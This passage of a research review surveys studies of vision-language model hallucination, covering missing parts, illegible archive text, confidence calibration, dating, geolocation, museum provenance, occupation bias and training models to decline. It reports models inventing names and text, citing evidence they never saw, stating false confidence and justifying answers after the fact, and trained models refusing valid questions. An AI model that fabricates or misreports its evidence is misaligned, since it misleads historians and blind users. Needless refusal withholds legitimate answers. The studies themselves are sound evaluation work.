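Huang and colleagues also came close to testing the visible-only request. To check whether any extra text would change the model's attention, they used a second prompt. They call it neutral, but it tells the model to describe only what is actually visible, leave out anything it is unsure of, avoid using prior knowledge, and hedge anything uncertain. They report the prompt's effect on the model's attention but not on its answers.

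Having the model describe the picture before reasoning about it is an older idea. In 2024, Ghosh and colleagues proposed a version called visual description grounded decoding (VDGD). The model first writes a description, which goes into the prompt ahead of the question. While the model answers, the program also favours words that fit the description. The researchers reported fewer hallucinations on questions that needed reasoning. A user who only asks for a description first may not get the same benefit, because that doesn't change how the program picks words.

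*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), by Vo and colleagues, shows that an instruction may do little when the model misreads the image. They altered familiar images, for instance by adding a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo, and asked leading commercial models from early 2025 to count. Average accuracy was about 17%. Telling the models to rely only on the image, or to double-check their answers, raised it by about 2 percentage points. Newer models may count better, but the problem is hard to fix with a prompt, because a model that reads four stripes as three can follow the instruction and still list "three stripes" as visible.

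## Whether details labelled visible are really there

The owner of the bakery print can check in seconds whether the sleeve has a dark band, but a blind user can't, and a historian searching thousands of scans won't check each one. A labelled description helps them only if the details marked "visible" are really in the image.

### Photographs with a part missing

*MissingBench-Verified* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested models on photographs of objects with an expected part erased, such as the horizontal stabiliser on a plane's tail. The researchers chose 118 photographs by hand and erased one part from each, mostly with an image-editing model. People discarded edits that had failed or looked unnatural. In results published in July 2026, ten models wrote out their reasoning and then judged whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

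The models scored 93.2 to 98.3% on the unedited photographs, where either of the first two answers counted as correct. The table gives percentages for the edited photographs, where only "not visible" was correct. For the last two columns, the researchers also gave the model a simulated detector result, before or after its first answer.

| Model | Clearly visible | Hard to see | Not visible (correct) | Correct, detector result before | Correct, detector result after |
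|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 22.9 | 1.7 | 75.4 | 72.0 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 27.1 | 2.5 | 70.3 | 72.9 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 16.9 | 58.5 | 65.3 | 66.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.2 | 9.3 | 58.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 57.6 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| GLM 4.6V | 46.6 | 0.8 | 52.5 | 61.0 | 56.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.3 | 24.6 | 49.2 | 61.9 | 52.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 29.7 | 22.0 | 48.3 | 66.1 | 73.7 |
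| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 51.7 | 0.8 | 47.5 | 64.4 | 56.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.1 | 39.8 | 44.1 | 57.6 | 48.3 |

Without the detector result, even the best model reported a missing part as present in about a quarter of the photographs, and four models did so in more than half. A model that called everything visible would have scored 100% on the unedited photographs, so the high scores there don't prove that the models used the images carefully. The errors probably come from the language prior, which favours stabilisers because planes normally have them. An eleventh model, NegAwareQwen-27B, got only 42.5% right despite earlier training on pictures with missing parts, perhaps because the gaps in those pictures were easy to spot.

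### A hedge that still asserts something

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score of the ten models, but it also called missing parts clearly visible less often than any other. Most of its wrong answers were "hard to see". Qwen 3.5 Flash scored about the same, but nearly all of its wrong answers were flat assertions.

"Hard to see" is a weaker hedge than it sounds, because calling a part "visible but hard to see" still means that the part is there and that the picture makes it difficult to see. "Possibly a dog" leaves open whether there is a dog at all. If a model listed "a wedding ring, hard to make out" under "Visible", most readers would probably conclude that the woman wore a ring.

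The phrase "hard to see" might still be a useful warning if a model rarely used it for parts that were really there. Guo and colleagues report only the combined share of "clearly visible" and "hard to see" answers for the unedited photographs, so their results don't show whether this was the case. They also gave the models no way to answer that they couldn't tell, and some "hard to see" answers may have meant that. A prompt for a labelled description can avoid this problem by requiring the model to put anything that may or may not be there under "Unknown".

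### Detectors, image tools and more reasoning

The simulated detector always reported, correctly, that it had not found the part. Nine of the ten models did better when the prompt included this result before they answered. Nine also did better when the result came after their first answer, though not the same nine. Qwen 3.5 Plus improved most, from 48.3% to 73.7%, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Kimi K2.5 ever got more than 75% right.

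Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the models resist correction. But a real detector's failure to find a part is weak evidence that the part is absent, so a model that gives it little weight isn't necessarily resisting correction. When the researchers tried the detector OWLv2 at its default setting, it found only 47.4% of the parts in the unedited photographs. At a more sensitive setting it found 80.5%, but correctly reported only 41.5% of the erased parts as absent. The simulated result also came with a low confidence score, which the researchers meant as a sign that the part was absent, but which a model could have read as a sign that the detector was unsure.

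Three models could also crop the photographs and adjust their brightness and contrast. Gemini 3 Flash Preview rose from 70.3% to 75.2% and Qwen 3.5 Flash from 47.5% to 51.7%, while Qwen 3.5 Plus stayed at 48.3%. In one case, a model cropped a photograph to the right area and the crop clearly showed that the stabiliser was missing, but the model concluded that it had cropped the stabiliser out.

More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.2. It got 65.3% right with no reasoning and 57.6% at the highest setting, a drop that could be due to chance. Its "clearly visible" answers fell from 26.3% to 20.3%, while its "hard to see" answers rose from 8.5% to 22.0%. Guo and colleagues argue that the lack of a significant difference supports their view that the error is deeply embedded in the model. With so few photographs, however, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

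They describe the test as a stress test meant to show that the problem exists, not to rank models or measure how common it is. With 118 photographs, a score near 50% is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way, so the order of the lower half of the table means little. They also chose the pictures to be difficult. On RH-Bench, an existing test of hallucination, Gemini 3 Flash scored 86.0% and Qwen 3.5 Flash 75.6%. Because every question named the missing part, the results don't show how often a model would mention that part unprompted in a description.

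### Illegible text

Writing is often the best clue to where a picture comes from, so a false reading listed as visible can lead to further errors. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, had 17 systems transcribe 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. The pages are mostly typewritten government documents, scanned from microfilm and often badly degraded. People use the archive to investigate human rights abuses, so the names in it are especially important.

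The study, from July 2026, measures accuracy by character error rate (CER):

$$\text{CER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of character substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to correct the transcription, and $N$ is the number of characters in the correct text.

Qwen 3.6, a general-purpose vision-language model, had the lowest median character error rate, 1.72%, when run in its reasoning mode. DocTR, the best of the traditional text-recognition programs, had a median of 5.74%. But Qwen failed so badly on some pages that its mean across the whole collection was 11.17%, slightly worse than DocTR's 10.23%.

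A page with a low character error rate (CER) can still contain a serious mistake, because CER counts every character equally. On a page of 2,000 characters, changing "Dawson" to "Lawson" adds only 0.05 percentage points to the CER. Gardella and colleagues found that models replaced the names of people and countries with other plausible ones, usually where the original was clearly legible. Some models also added names to lists of people.

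Where a patch of the page contained no readable text, most of the models shown wrote plausible words anyway. The researchers had told the models that accepted a free-form prompt not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" only where the text was unreadable. Different models produced different words for the same patch, which suggests the words came from the language prior. The researchers illustrate these errors with examples but don't count them, and they tested only models they could run on their own computers.

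Models also corrected spelling inconsistently and without marking the changes. Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas" but left "permamentes" as it was. A corrected word may be easier to read, but a historian might want to know how the typist spelled it.

The prompt only let the models write a damaged word as ordinary text or mark it illegible. A model that can read half a name needs a third option, such as putting square brackets around the letters it restored. Without them, "DAWSON" looks the same whether the model read all six letters or only the last three, so a reader can't tell which letters to check against another source. Brackets wouldn't expose a wrong name that a model substituted for a legible one, because the model has no reason to treat that name as restored.

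### Claims that the picture leaves open

A model that labels claims also has to recognise when the evidence doesn't settle them. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, tested this in October 2026 with claims about where objects are, how many there are, and the order in which they appear in a video. If $F$ is the set of facts established by the evidence and $c$ is a claim, their three labels are

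$$\begin{aligned}\text{supported:} &\quad F \vdash c\\ \text{contradictory:} &\quad F \vdash \neg c\\ \text{unknown:} &\quad F \nvdash c \ \text{ and } \ F \nvdash \neg c\end{aligned}$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means that the facts establish the claim under the rules the researchers allow. The prompt included the reminder "Missing information is not negative evidence."

The test has 24,396 claims. Most come in pairs of one supported and one contradictory claim that differ by a single change, such as swapping the two objects in "the chair is left of the table". Another 2,500 are unknown. The table shows the percentage of unknown and contradictory claims that some of the open models labelled correctly.

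| Model | Unknown claims recognised | Contradictory claims recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88 | 1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 72 | 49 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 70 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 55 | 36 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 40 | 68 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 35 | 68 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking | 13 | 26 |

The first row shows why the rate for unknown claims means little by itself. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did well on unknown claims but recognised almost no contradictions and, judging by its overall score, only about a third of the supported claims. An "unknown" from this model therefore gives a reader very little information. InternVL3.5-14B was much better at spotting contradictions, but its 35% on unknown claims is close to what random choice among three labels would give.

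Zhang and Lu report only overall results for the commercial models. GPT-5.4 labelled 58.4% of all claims correctly and Claude Opus 4.7 labelled 56.6%, but these scores mostly reflect supported and contradictory claims.

Training can make a model worse at identifying claims that the available evidence can't settle. When Zhang and Lu trained Qwen3.5-9B on spatial facts and the correct labels, the share of pairs in which it judged both claims correctly rose from 44% to 87%. Its accuracy on all claims rose only from 56.5% to 58.3%, because it became more likely to give a definite answer when the evidence was missing. The published scores imply that it identified at least 29% of the unknown claims in the test set before training and at most about 9% afterwards.

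A model may also report a visible fact correctly and then fail to use it. Qwen3.5-9B counted objects correctly in 100 of 160 cases, but in 50 of those it answered wrongly when asked separately what the count would be after two hypothetical changes. When the prompt included the correct starting number, it got all 50 right. This somewhat supports writing down the visible details first and including them in the request for an interpretation, provided someone has checked them.

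### Stated confidence

A user might hope to spot false claims by asking the model how confident it is. For this to work, the model's confidence has to match its accuracy, a property called calibration. Claims it makes with 90% confidence should be right about 90% of the time. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, measured this for ten models on questions about images and videos. They sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE):

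$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is one group, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in it, and $n$ is the total number of answers. The difference is between the group's accuracy and its average stated confidence. A model with a stated confidence of 90% on every answer and an accuracy of 60% would have an ECE of 0.30.

Most of the models were overconfident. On MMMU-Pro's academic questions, GPT-4.1 was right 65.0% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.321. If it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence must have been about 97%. OpenAI's o3 was much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.047 and 73.7% accuracy, but its ECE rose to 0.242 on MathVista, a test of math questions about pictures. These results are from May 2025, and newer models may be better calibrated.

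A low ECE doesn't mean that the confidence reflects what the model detected in a particular picture, because a model could learn how often it is right on each type of question and give that number for every question of that type. *VL-Calibration* (April 2026), a training method, is meant to link confidence more closely to the evidence. The model describes the image and rates its confidence in the description, then reasons towards an answer and rates its confidence in the reasoning. The method takes the harmonic mean of the two ratings, so one low rating pulls the result down. For example, ratings of 0.9 for the description and 0.3 for the reasoning give 0.45.

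Yang, Han and colleagues tested whether such confidence ratings depend on what the model has written in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (September 2026). They replaced the model's account of what it saw with a different one and left the image, question, reasoning and answer unchanged. Qwen3-VL-4B's ratings hardly changed in about 40% of comparisons. Training the model with the VL-Calibration method was meant to tie confidence to the visual account, but it made the ratings less sensitive to that account, and they hardly changed in 82 to 90% of comparisons.

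The models could still see the image, so they may have based their confidence on it instead of the replaced text. That would be a reasonable way to rate an answer, but not to rate the account itself. The experiments also covered only small models and mathematical questions, so they don't show how larger models rate their descriptions of photographs.

Yang and colleagues also looked at places where a model's reasoning included an expression of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me recheck". They measured the model's confidence just before each expression and again at the end of the sentence. Neither model's confidence fell systematically. In one example, Qwen3-VL-4B corrected itself repeatedly, reached a wrong answer, and rated its confidence at 9 out of 10.

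## How good the inferences are: dates, places, origins and people

A model can correctly label a statement "inferred", name the visible detail behind it, and still be wrong. How often that happens depends on the user's question. In recent tests, the best models usually named the right country for a street scene, but they rarely got a museum object's whole catalogue entry right.

### Dates

*Blind Dates* (Barancová, Wevers and van Noord, 2023) tested OpenCLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption but doesn't write text, on press photographs from 1950 to 1999, nearly all of them black and white. OpenCLIP compared each test photograph with the caption "a photograph from the year 1950" and the same caption for every other year, and the best match counted as its answer. Its answers were wrong by 15.8 years on average. For photographs spread evenly over those 50 years, always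 answering 1975 would be wrong by only about 12.5 years on average.

The guesses tended to be too early. When the researchers coloured the photographs artificially, the average error fell to 13.2 years and the guesses moved later, so the model had probably learned to associate black and white with age. It dated a 1999 photograph of a church to 1952 in black and white, but to 1999 in colour. After further training on photographs with known dates, the bias disappeared and the average error fell to 6.65 years. The trained model did better on pictures with people in them, perhaps because clothes and hairstyles change quickly. That is encouraging for the bakery print, but an average error of almost seven years is too large to justify dating it to a single year like 1918.

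Models have improved since then. Li, Chen and Wang (2026), in *GTPred*, asked 15 models for the year and place of 370 photographs spanning more than 120 years. When the model and the answer key each give a single year, the score is

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|\hat{Y} - Y|}{T_{\max}}\right)$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's year, $Y$ the true year and $T_{\max}$ the error at which the score reaches zero. Gemini 3 Pro had the best average at 0.88, GPT-5.1 got 0.73, and the best open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, got 0.59. These are not shares of correct answers, because a near miss earns most of the credit. The photographs also come from a website that explains the solutions to a guessing game, so each one has clues that somebody was able to write up. Many family photographs don't.

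A model may also recall a date instead of working it out. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) tested this with buildings, sorted by how many views their Wikipedia pages had. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 24.2 on buildings with fewer than 100 views and 58.4 on those with more than 100,000. CLIP and three related models scored lower on the famous buildings than on the obscure ones, so the famous ones don't seem to have been easier to date by their looks. Gemini's lower score is therefore the better guide to how well it would date an unknown bakery.

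A range usually conveys the uncertainty of an estimated date better than a single year does. *Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a method that gives each artwork a central date and a calibrated interval. Calibrating intervals means adjusting their width on works with known dates until a chosen share of them contain the true date. The ranges that models give in chats, such as "about 1900 to 1930", are normally not calibrated, so nobody knows how often they contain the true date.

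### Details that contradict the date

Someone dating a photograph also has to notice anything that doesn't fit the period. Park, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *AnachroBench*, used an image-editing model to insert an object that came into use after 1930, such as a golf cart or a helicopter, into photographs dated between 1870 and 1929 from eight countries. They kept 1,600 pairs of original and edited photographs in which two people found the edit convincing. They then asked each model whether the object was in the picture, and whether the scene fitted a stated country and period.

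Many models identified the object but still accepted the period. One recognised a drone but judged the scene consistent with France between 1870 and 1919. The figures below cover only edited photographs in which the model or person correctly identified the object.

| | Rejected the stated setting |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.1% |
| Human evaluators | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% |
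| GPT-4o | 73.8% |
| CogVLM2-19B | 63.7% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 22.8% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.0% |

When Park and colleagues inserted objects that did suit the period, the commercial models accepted 84 to 99.6% of the scenes in which they had detected the object, so they weren't simply reacting to signs of editing.

The researchers then gave six models 84 difficult pairs and asked for the evidence behind each answer about the edited picture. The models mentioned the inserted object in 165 of the 175 correct answers, but in only 28 of the 329 wrong ones. They had all recognised it when asked about it directly, so in most of the wrong answers they seem to have relied on the general look of the scene and ignored the one detail that mattered.

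Adding a note about when the object came into use helped some models a lot. GPT-4o judged both pictures correctly in 10.7% of the difficult pairs without the note and in 92.9% with it. Llama 3.2 stayed at 4.8%. A user could try something similar by asking a model when each visible object became common before asking it to date the image. However, the researchers supplied the correct dates in this experiment, and a model might get them wrong.

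The test used yes-or-no questions, so it doesn't show how often a model would overlook such a detail in a free description. Its objects are also obviously wrong for the supposed date, and a coat that went out of fashion ten years before that date would be much harder to catch.

### Places

*GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can work out where a photograph was taken and whether they can explain how they did it. It used 500 street scenes from GeoGuessr, a game in which players do the same. Three expert players, including the reigning world champion, wrote 800 explanations listing the details they had relied on, such as road markings, soil and the shape of poles.

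A language model then compared the explanations by scoring, from 0 to 100, how well each point in one matched the points in the other. It did this in both directions, and F1 combines the two averages. As a baseline, the researchers gave a language model the correct country and city and had it write an explanation without seeing the picture.

| | Right country | Match with expert explanations (F1) |
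|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 90.0–97.3% | 56.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2% | 43.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.4% | 40.2 |
| GPT-5 | 88.4% | 42.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.8% | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.4% | 22.4 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 58.4% | 24.0 |
| Model told the place, no picture | – | 18.1 |

The best models named the right country nearly as often as the experts, but their explanations did not come close to the experts'. GPT-4.1 named the right country much less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the two models' explanations matched the experts' about equally well. The two small open models explained their answers little better than a model that was not given the picture.

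The F1 figures are rough. Experts choose different details, so they score only 56.7% against each other, and the judging model's scores differed from human scores by about 12 points on average. But the published examples show that the explanations also contain real faults. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated a roadside post as typically German in a picture from Czechia. In another case it correctly chose Ukraine, but cited letters it claimed to read in a blur on a bus stop and a confirming search on Google Maps, which it had no access to.

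In the Ukrainian case, the answer was right but the stated evidence was unreliable. Talreja and colleagues noticed that models often begin with the conclusion and then offer details to justify it. A model could fill in the evidence column of a labelled description the same way.

Accuracy also varies a lot with the pictures. GPT-4.1 named the right country for 77.8% of the GeoGuessr scenes, but for 97.7% of a set of images in *From Pixels to Places* (2025). It named the right city for 60.0% of that second set. *Pinpoint* (2026) warns that several common tests draw on Flickr, a photo-sharing site where English-speaking and densely populated regions are overrepresented. A high score on such a test is weak evidence that a model can locate a village street in other regions.

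### Where a museum object comes from

Museum objects are a harder test because their appearance can suggest the wrong culture. For example, a potter in New Jersey could copy a Dutch vase. In *Pothen*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed nine models pictures of 750 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty and asked for five catalogue fields. A language model graded the answers against the curators' records, and its grades matched human judgements about 88% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

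| Model | Culture | Period | Origin | Creator | Title | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Flash | 65.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 | 40.1 | 32.5 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 59.1 | 50.3 | 51.1 | 39.1 | 34.9 | 7.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.9 | 49.5 | 46.0 | 42.4 | 29.8 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.7 | 39.6 | 42.0 | 33.3 | 22.1 | 2.1 |

No model got all five fields right for more than 7.9% of the objects. The title was part of the reason, since even the human annotators often disagreed on it. The models got the other four fields right 13.3% of the time overall.

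The scores in the creator column overstate how well the models identify makers, because answering "unknown" counts as correct when the museum doesn't know the maker either. On the 423 objects with a named maker, GPT-5.4-mini was right only 13.5% of the time. Most of the models tested were small or cheap versions, and larger ones may do better.

The pictures helped GPT-4.1-mini, whose score for culture fell from 60.3% to 31.5% when it got only the museum's name and the object's title. But the models often read the style correctly and drew the wrong conclusion from it. GPT-4.1-mini identified an American butter dish from 1885 as French and eighteenth-century, while Qwen-VL-Max identified it as Japanese and Pixtral-12B as Chinese. GPT-4.1-mini also attributed an American celery vase to a Dutch Delftware workshop. Qwen3-VL-Flash correctly named the American factory that made one dish but described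 the dish as European.

Jiang and colleagues also scored the fields that the museum had left empty, counting an expression of uncertainty as right and a definite answer as wrong. The models' answers expressed uncertainty 65% of the time, so roughly a third supplied something the curators had not. Some of those answers may be true, since an empty field can also mean that nobody has filled it in yet, but a reader would have no record to check them against.

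### What a stranger does for a living

Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2026), in *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models*, gave five small open models 420 cropped photographs of faces. They told the models to pick one of 32 occupations, including engineer, homemaker and criminal, "despite the limited context", so the models couldn't answer that a face doesn't show a person's job.

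The study measures what the models guess when a photograph contains almost no evidence. It can't measure accuracy, because nobody knows what the people in the photographs really did. The models chose "homemaker" and "social worker" more often for women than for men, and most often for Indian women. They chose "criminal" and "business owner" more often for men.

The models' stated reasons were no better. Qwen2.5-VL-3B cited a smile as evidence that a man was an engineer and that a woman was a homemaker. It also cited a turban as evidence that its wearer was a criminal, while LLaVA-1.5-13B cited a turban as evidence that its wearer was a homemaker. Asking for reasons lowered some of the peaks in the models' choices but left the same overall skew.

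"Engineer, because he is smiling" would satisfy a prompt that only asks for a visible detail behind each inference, even though a smile is not evidence of a job. If the image shows only a face, the right entry is "unknown".

### The typical in place of the particular

Even a correct inference may describe the kind of thing in the picture rather than the particular thing. A second study by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, *Polytropos* (2026), tried to measure this by turning descriptions back into pictures. Five models described 374 museum objects, and an image generator drew a new picture from each description without seeing the original photograph. GPT-4.1-mini then named the culture each object came from using only the new picture, and did the same with the original photographs.

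It recognised the recorded culture in 52.1% of the photographs and in 54.6 to 59.1% of the new pictures, depending on which model had written the description. The culture was therefore slightly easier to recognise in a picture drawn from a description than in a photograph of the real object. The difference was clear for only two of the five models and could be due to chance for the others. For 16 to 21% of the objects, it recognised the culture in only one of the two images.

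Most of the new pictures did not preserve the particular object. GPT-4.1-mini claimed to recognise a specific object in only about 9 of the 1,821 new pictures (0.49%), and just one of those claims matched the museum catalogues.

Jiang and colleagues' explanation is that a describer who doesn't know an object fills the gaps with what is usual for its kind. In their examples, a model described a figure as facing the viewer, although readers of the picture thought it showed the figure's back. Visible yellow was described as gold. Stone panels whose pattern is natural, according to the museum's account, were described as ink on stone in the tradition of Chinese scholar-painters. Each change makes the object seem more typical of its culture. Calling the woman outside the bakery a "war widow" similarly replaces an unknown person with a familiar type.

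The generator alone may have caused much of this effect. No description covers everything, so the generator has to fill in the rest, presumably with typical details. If a description left out a chip in the rim, the new vase would have a perfect rim even if the description were accurate. The recogniser may be better at classifying clean, typical pictures than photographs of worn objects. The describing models also received catalogue information with the photographs, so in some descriptions they may have repeated the catalogue's facts about the culture instead of inferring them.

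Museum descriptions of 230 of the objects went through the same generator and recogniser, which provides a partial check. In the images generated from these descriptions, 10.9% of the objects became recognisable when they had not been in their photographs, and 11.7% stopped being recognisable. With the models' descriptions, 10.9 to 15.2% became recognisable and 9.1 to 11.7% stopped. So the generator doesn't always make objects look more typical, but the gap between curators and models is small, and almost zero for LLaVA-OneVision.

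The 0.49% is even weaker evidence, because a model that can hardly identify objects from their photographs can't be used to measure how much a description has lost. GPT-4.1-mini marked only 2.7% of the original photographs as recognised, and the catalogues confirmed three objects, or 0.8% of the total.

The researchers also had another model try to identify objects from the descriptions. It named a specific object for 32.6% of the museum texts and for 7.8 to 13.0% of the models' texts about the same objects. But the catalogues confirmed fewer than a third of its answers for the museum texts. Museum texts may also contain information found neither in the images nor in the other catalogue fields, as de Oliveira and Costa (2026) report for *CHICO*, a collection of catalogue records and images.

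*Polytropos* therefore makes it plausible, mainly through its examples, that models replace particular details with typical ones. Its percentages can't be used to separate the describing model's effect from those of the generator and the recogniser.

### Why a story is weaker than its parts

Most of these tests score one fact at a time, but an account of a photograph joins several facts together. Suppose it contains five inferences, each 80% likely to be true. If they are independent, so that the truth of one doesn't change the odds of the others, the chance that all five are true is

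$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

On average, four of the five inferences will be true, so a reader who trusts any one of them will usually be right. But the whole account will contain at least one error about two times in three.

Inferences from one picture are rarely independent, though. The general rule multiplies each claim's probability given that the earlier ones are true:

$$P(A_1, \dots, A_5) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1) \cdots P(A_5 \mid A_1, \dots, A_4)$$

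An account can never be more likely to be entirely true than its least likely claim. If it makes five claims, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true can be anywhere from 0 to 80%. It is 80% if the claims are always true or false together, and 0 if exactly one claim is false every time, with each claim false in a fifth of the cases.

If GPT-5.4-mini's results on the five fields had been independent, it would have got all five right for 2.1% of the museum objects, which is the product of its scores on each field. It actually did so for 7.9%, because its correct answers tended to fall on the same objects, presumably ones it knew. That share could not have exceeded 34.9%, its score on the title, which was its weakest field.

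When one inference depends on another, a mistake in the first can also cause a mistake in the second. One photograph in the test by Li and colleagues shows a rally in San Francisco's Union Square, and its date, 1966, was a clue to the place. GPT-5.1 missed the signs that indicated the date, one of which referred to a member of the Beatles, and got the place wrong too. Five of six models scored higher on place when they also had to work out the date, and GPT-4.1 improved the most.

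In the bakery print, mourning, widowhood and the husband's death all depend on the band, so the user should check that first.

People tend to get this arithmetic backwards. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published experiments about an imaginary woman called Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about social justice. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. In one version, 85% of the students chose the second answer, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

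They explained that people judge how well a description fits their idea of Linda, and adding that she is a feminist improves the fit even though it lowers the probability. "She is a war widow who ran the family bakery alone" has the same appeal because it accounts for the band, the shop and the missing man, while "she may be in mourning" doesn't account for all three. Some critics reply that people take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. That may explain some of the answers, but it doesn't make a detailed story any likelier to be true.

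Tversky and Kahneman also found that people made the mistake much less often when asked how many out of 100 people fitted each description. The owner of the print can likewise imagine 100 women photographed with a dark band on one sleeve. Some would be in mourning, fewer would be widows, and fewer still would have lost a husband in the war and taken over his bakery.

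## Training models to decline, and checking them from outside

The owner of the print can imagine a hundred women with dark bands only after noticing that "war widow" is a guess. If prompting doesn't get a model to mark its guesses, developers can train it to decline when evidence is missing, and users or researchers can check its answers by other means.

### Training with the wrong picture

Ahmed and colleagues attribute mirages to ordinary training, which never rewards a model for declining. In October 2026 they published TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence), a training method that does reward declining.

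TIDE begins with the component that converts the image into a form the language model can use. For each question, the program compares five candidate images, one of which is the right one. Let $s_k$ be the cosine similarity between the question and candidate $k$, which is highest when their lists of numbers point in the same direction, and let $k=0$ be the right image. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = -\log\frac{e^{s_0/0.2}}{\sum_{k=0}^{4} e^{s_k/0.2}}$$

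It falls as the right image becomes more similar to the question than the other four images are. The answer to the question is not used yet.

Training then moves to the language model. Each of 3,000 questions appears four times: with its own image, with a black one, with a wrong image of the same kind, and with a wrong image of another kind. A question about a chest X-ray might come with another patient's X-ray and with a scanned invoice. For the question's own image, the target is the reference answer. For the other three, it is a sentence that declines to answer, either because the image is blank or because it doesn't show what the question asks about. The loss averages the four cases:

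$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \frac{1}{4}\Big(\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(A \mid Q, V)\right] + \sum_{u} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(d_u \mid Q, u)\right]\Big)$$

Here $u$ ranges over the blank image and the two wrong images, and $d_u$ is the declining sentence paired with each. The first term is the ordinary training loss.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 new questions, again in four versions each. GPT-5.5 judged the answers using a caption of the image the model had received. It counted an answer to a blank or wrong image as a mirage unless the answer pointed out the problem or described what the wrong image showed.

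Across 15 training runs on ten small open models, the mirage rate fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. The judge overcounts mirages, but human labels on a sample from Qwen2.5-VL-7B suggest a similar fall, from about 39% to 12%. The rate also fell from 38.0% to 5.2% on MMStar, an existing test that the researchers adapted with wrong images chosen in a different way.

Most of the remaining mirages occur when the model is given a wrong image of the same kind as the correct one. Averaged over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the mirage rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on blank images and from 23.7% to 3.5% on images of another kind, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on wrong images of the same kind. If a hospital system attached the wrong patient's X-ray, there would still be a considerable risk that the trained model would answer as if it were the right one.

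Training also makes the models decline some valid questions, meaning those shown with the right image. This false abstention rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across four Qwen runs that differed only in their random seed. The two runs with the fewest mirages (5.5% and 5.8%) declined about a quarter of the valid questions, while the other two declined 3.5% and 7.1% but had more than twice as many mirages. The lowest mirage rate in the headline range, 2.9%, came from a run of InternVL3-8B that declined 44.3% of the valid questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Developers can adjust this tradeoff after training. Making one Qwen model less inclined to decline lowered its false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0% on a development set, with a mirage rate of 10.3%.

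### Which examples made the difference

The researchers also retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different selections of examples, without the image-matching stage. The figures are percentages from the development set.

| Training examples | Mirages, blank image | Mirages, wrong image of same kind | Mirages, wrong image of another kind | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
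| Own image only | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Own image and blank | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
| All four versions | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |
| Generic refusal | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 0.4 |
| Rejecting false premises | 82.2 | 73.2 | 66.4 | 1.4 |

Generic-refusal training kept the declining sentence but used it only for unanswerable questions about the right image, with no blank or wrong images. The overall mirage rate was 77.3%, compared with 44.7% for the original model and 6.1% for the model trained on all four versions. Two further runs gave much the same result. Training on questions with false premises about a valid image, similar in aim to HalluVL-DPO, also left the rate high. Randomly chosen wrong images worked as well as carefully chosen ones, so the model seems to need examples of wrong images but not especially difficult ones.

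The image-matching stage appears to add little. With it, Qwen had a mirage rate of 6.0% and a false abstention rate of 29.2% on the development set. Leaving it out did almost no harm and avoided some needless refusals. Used alone, the stage raised the mirage rate on the held-out test from 45.0% to 72.6%. Ahmed and colleagues prove that a related loss rules out models that ignore the image, but the proof doesn't cover the version they used in TIDE.

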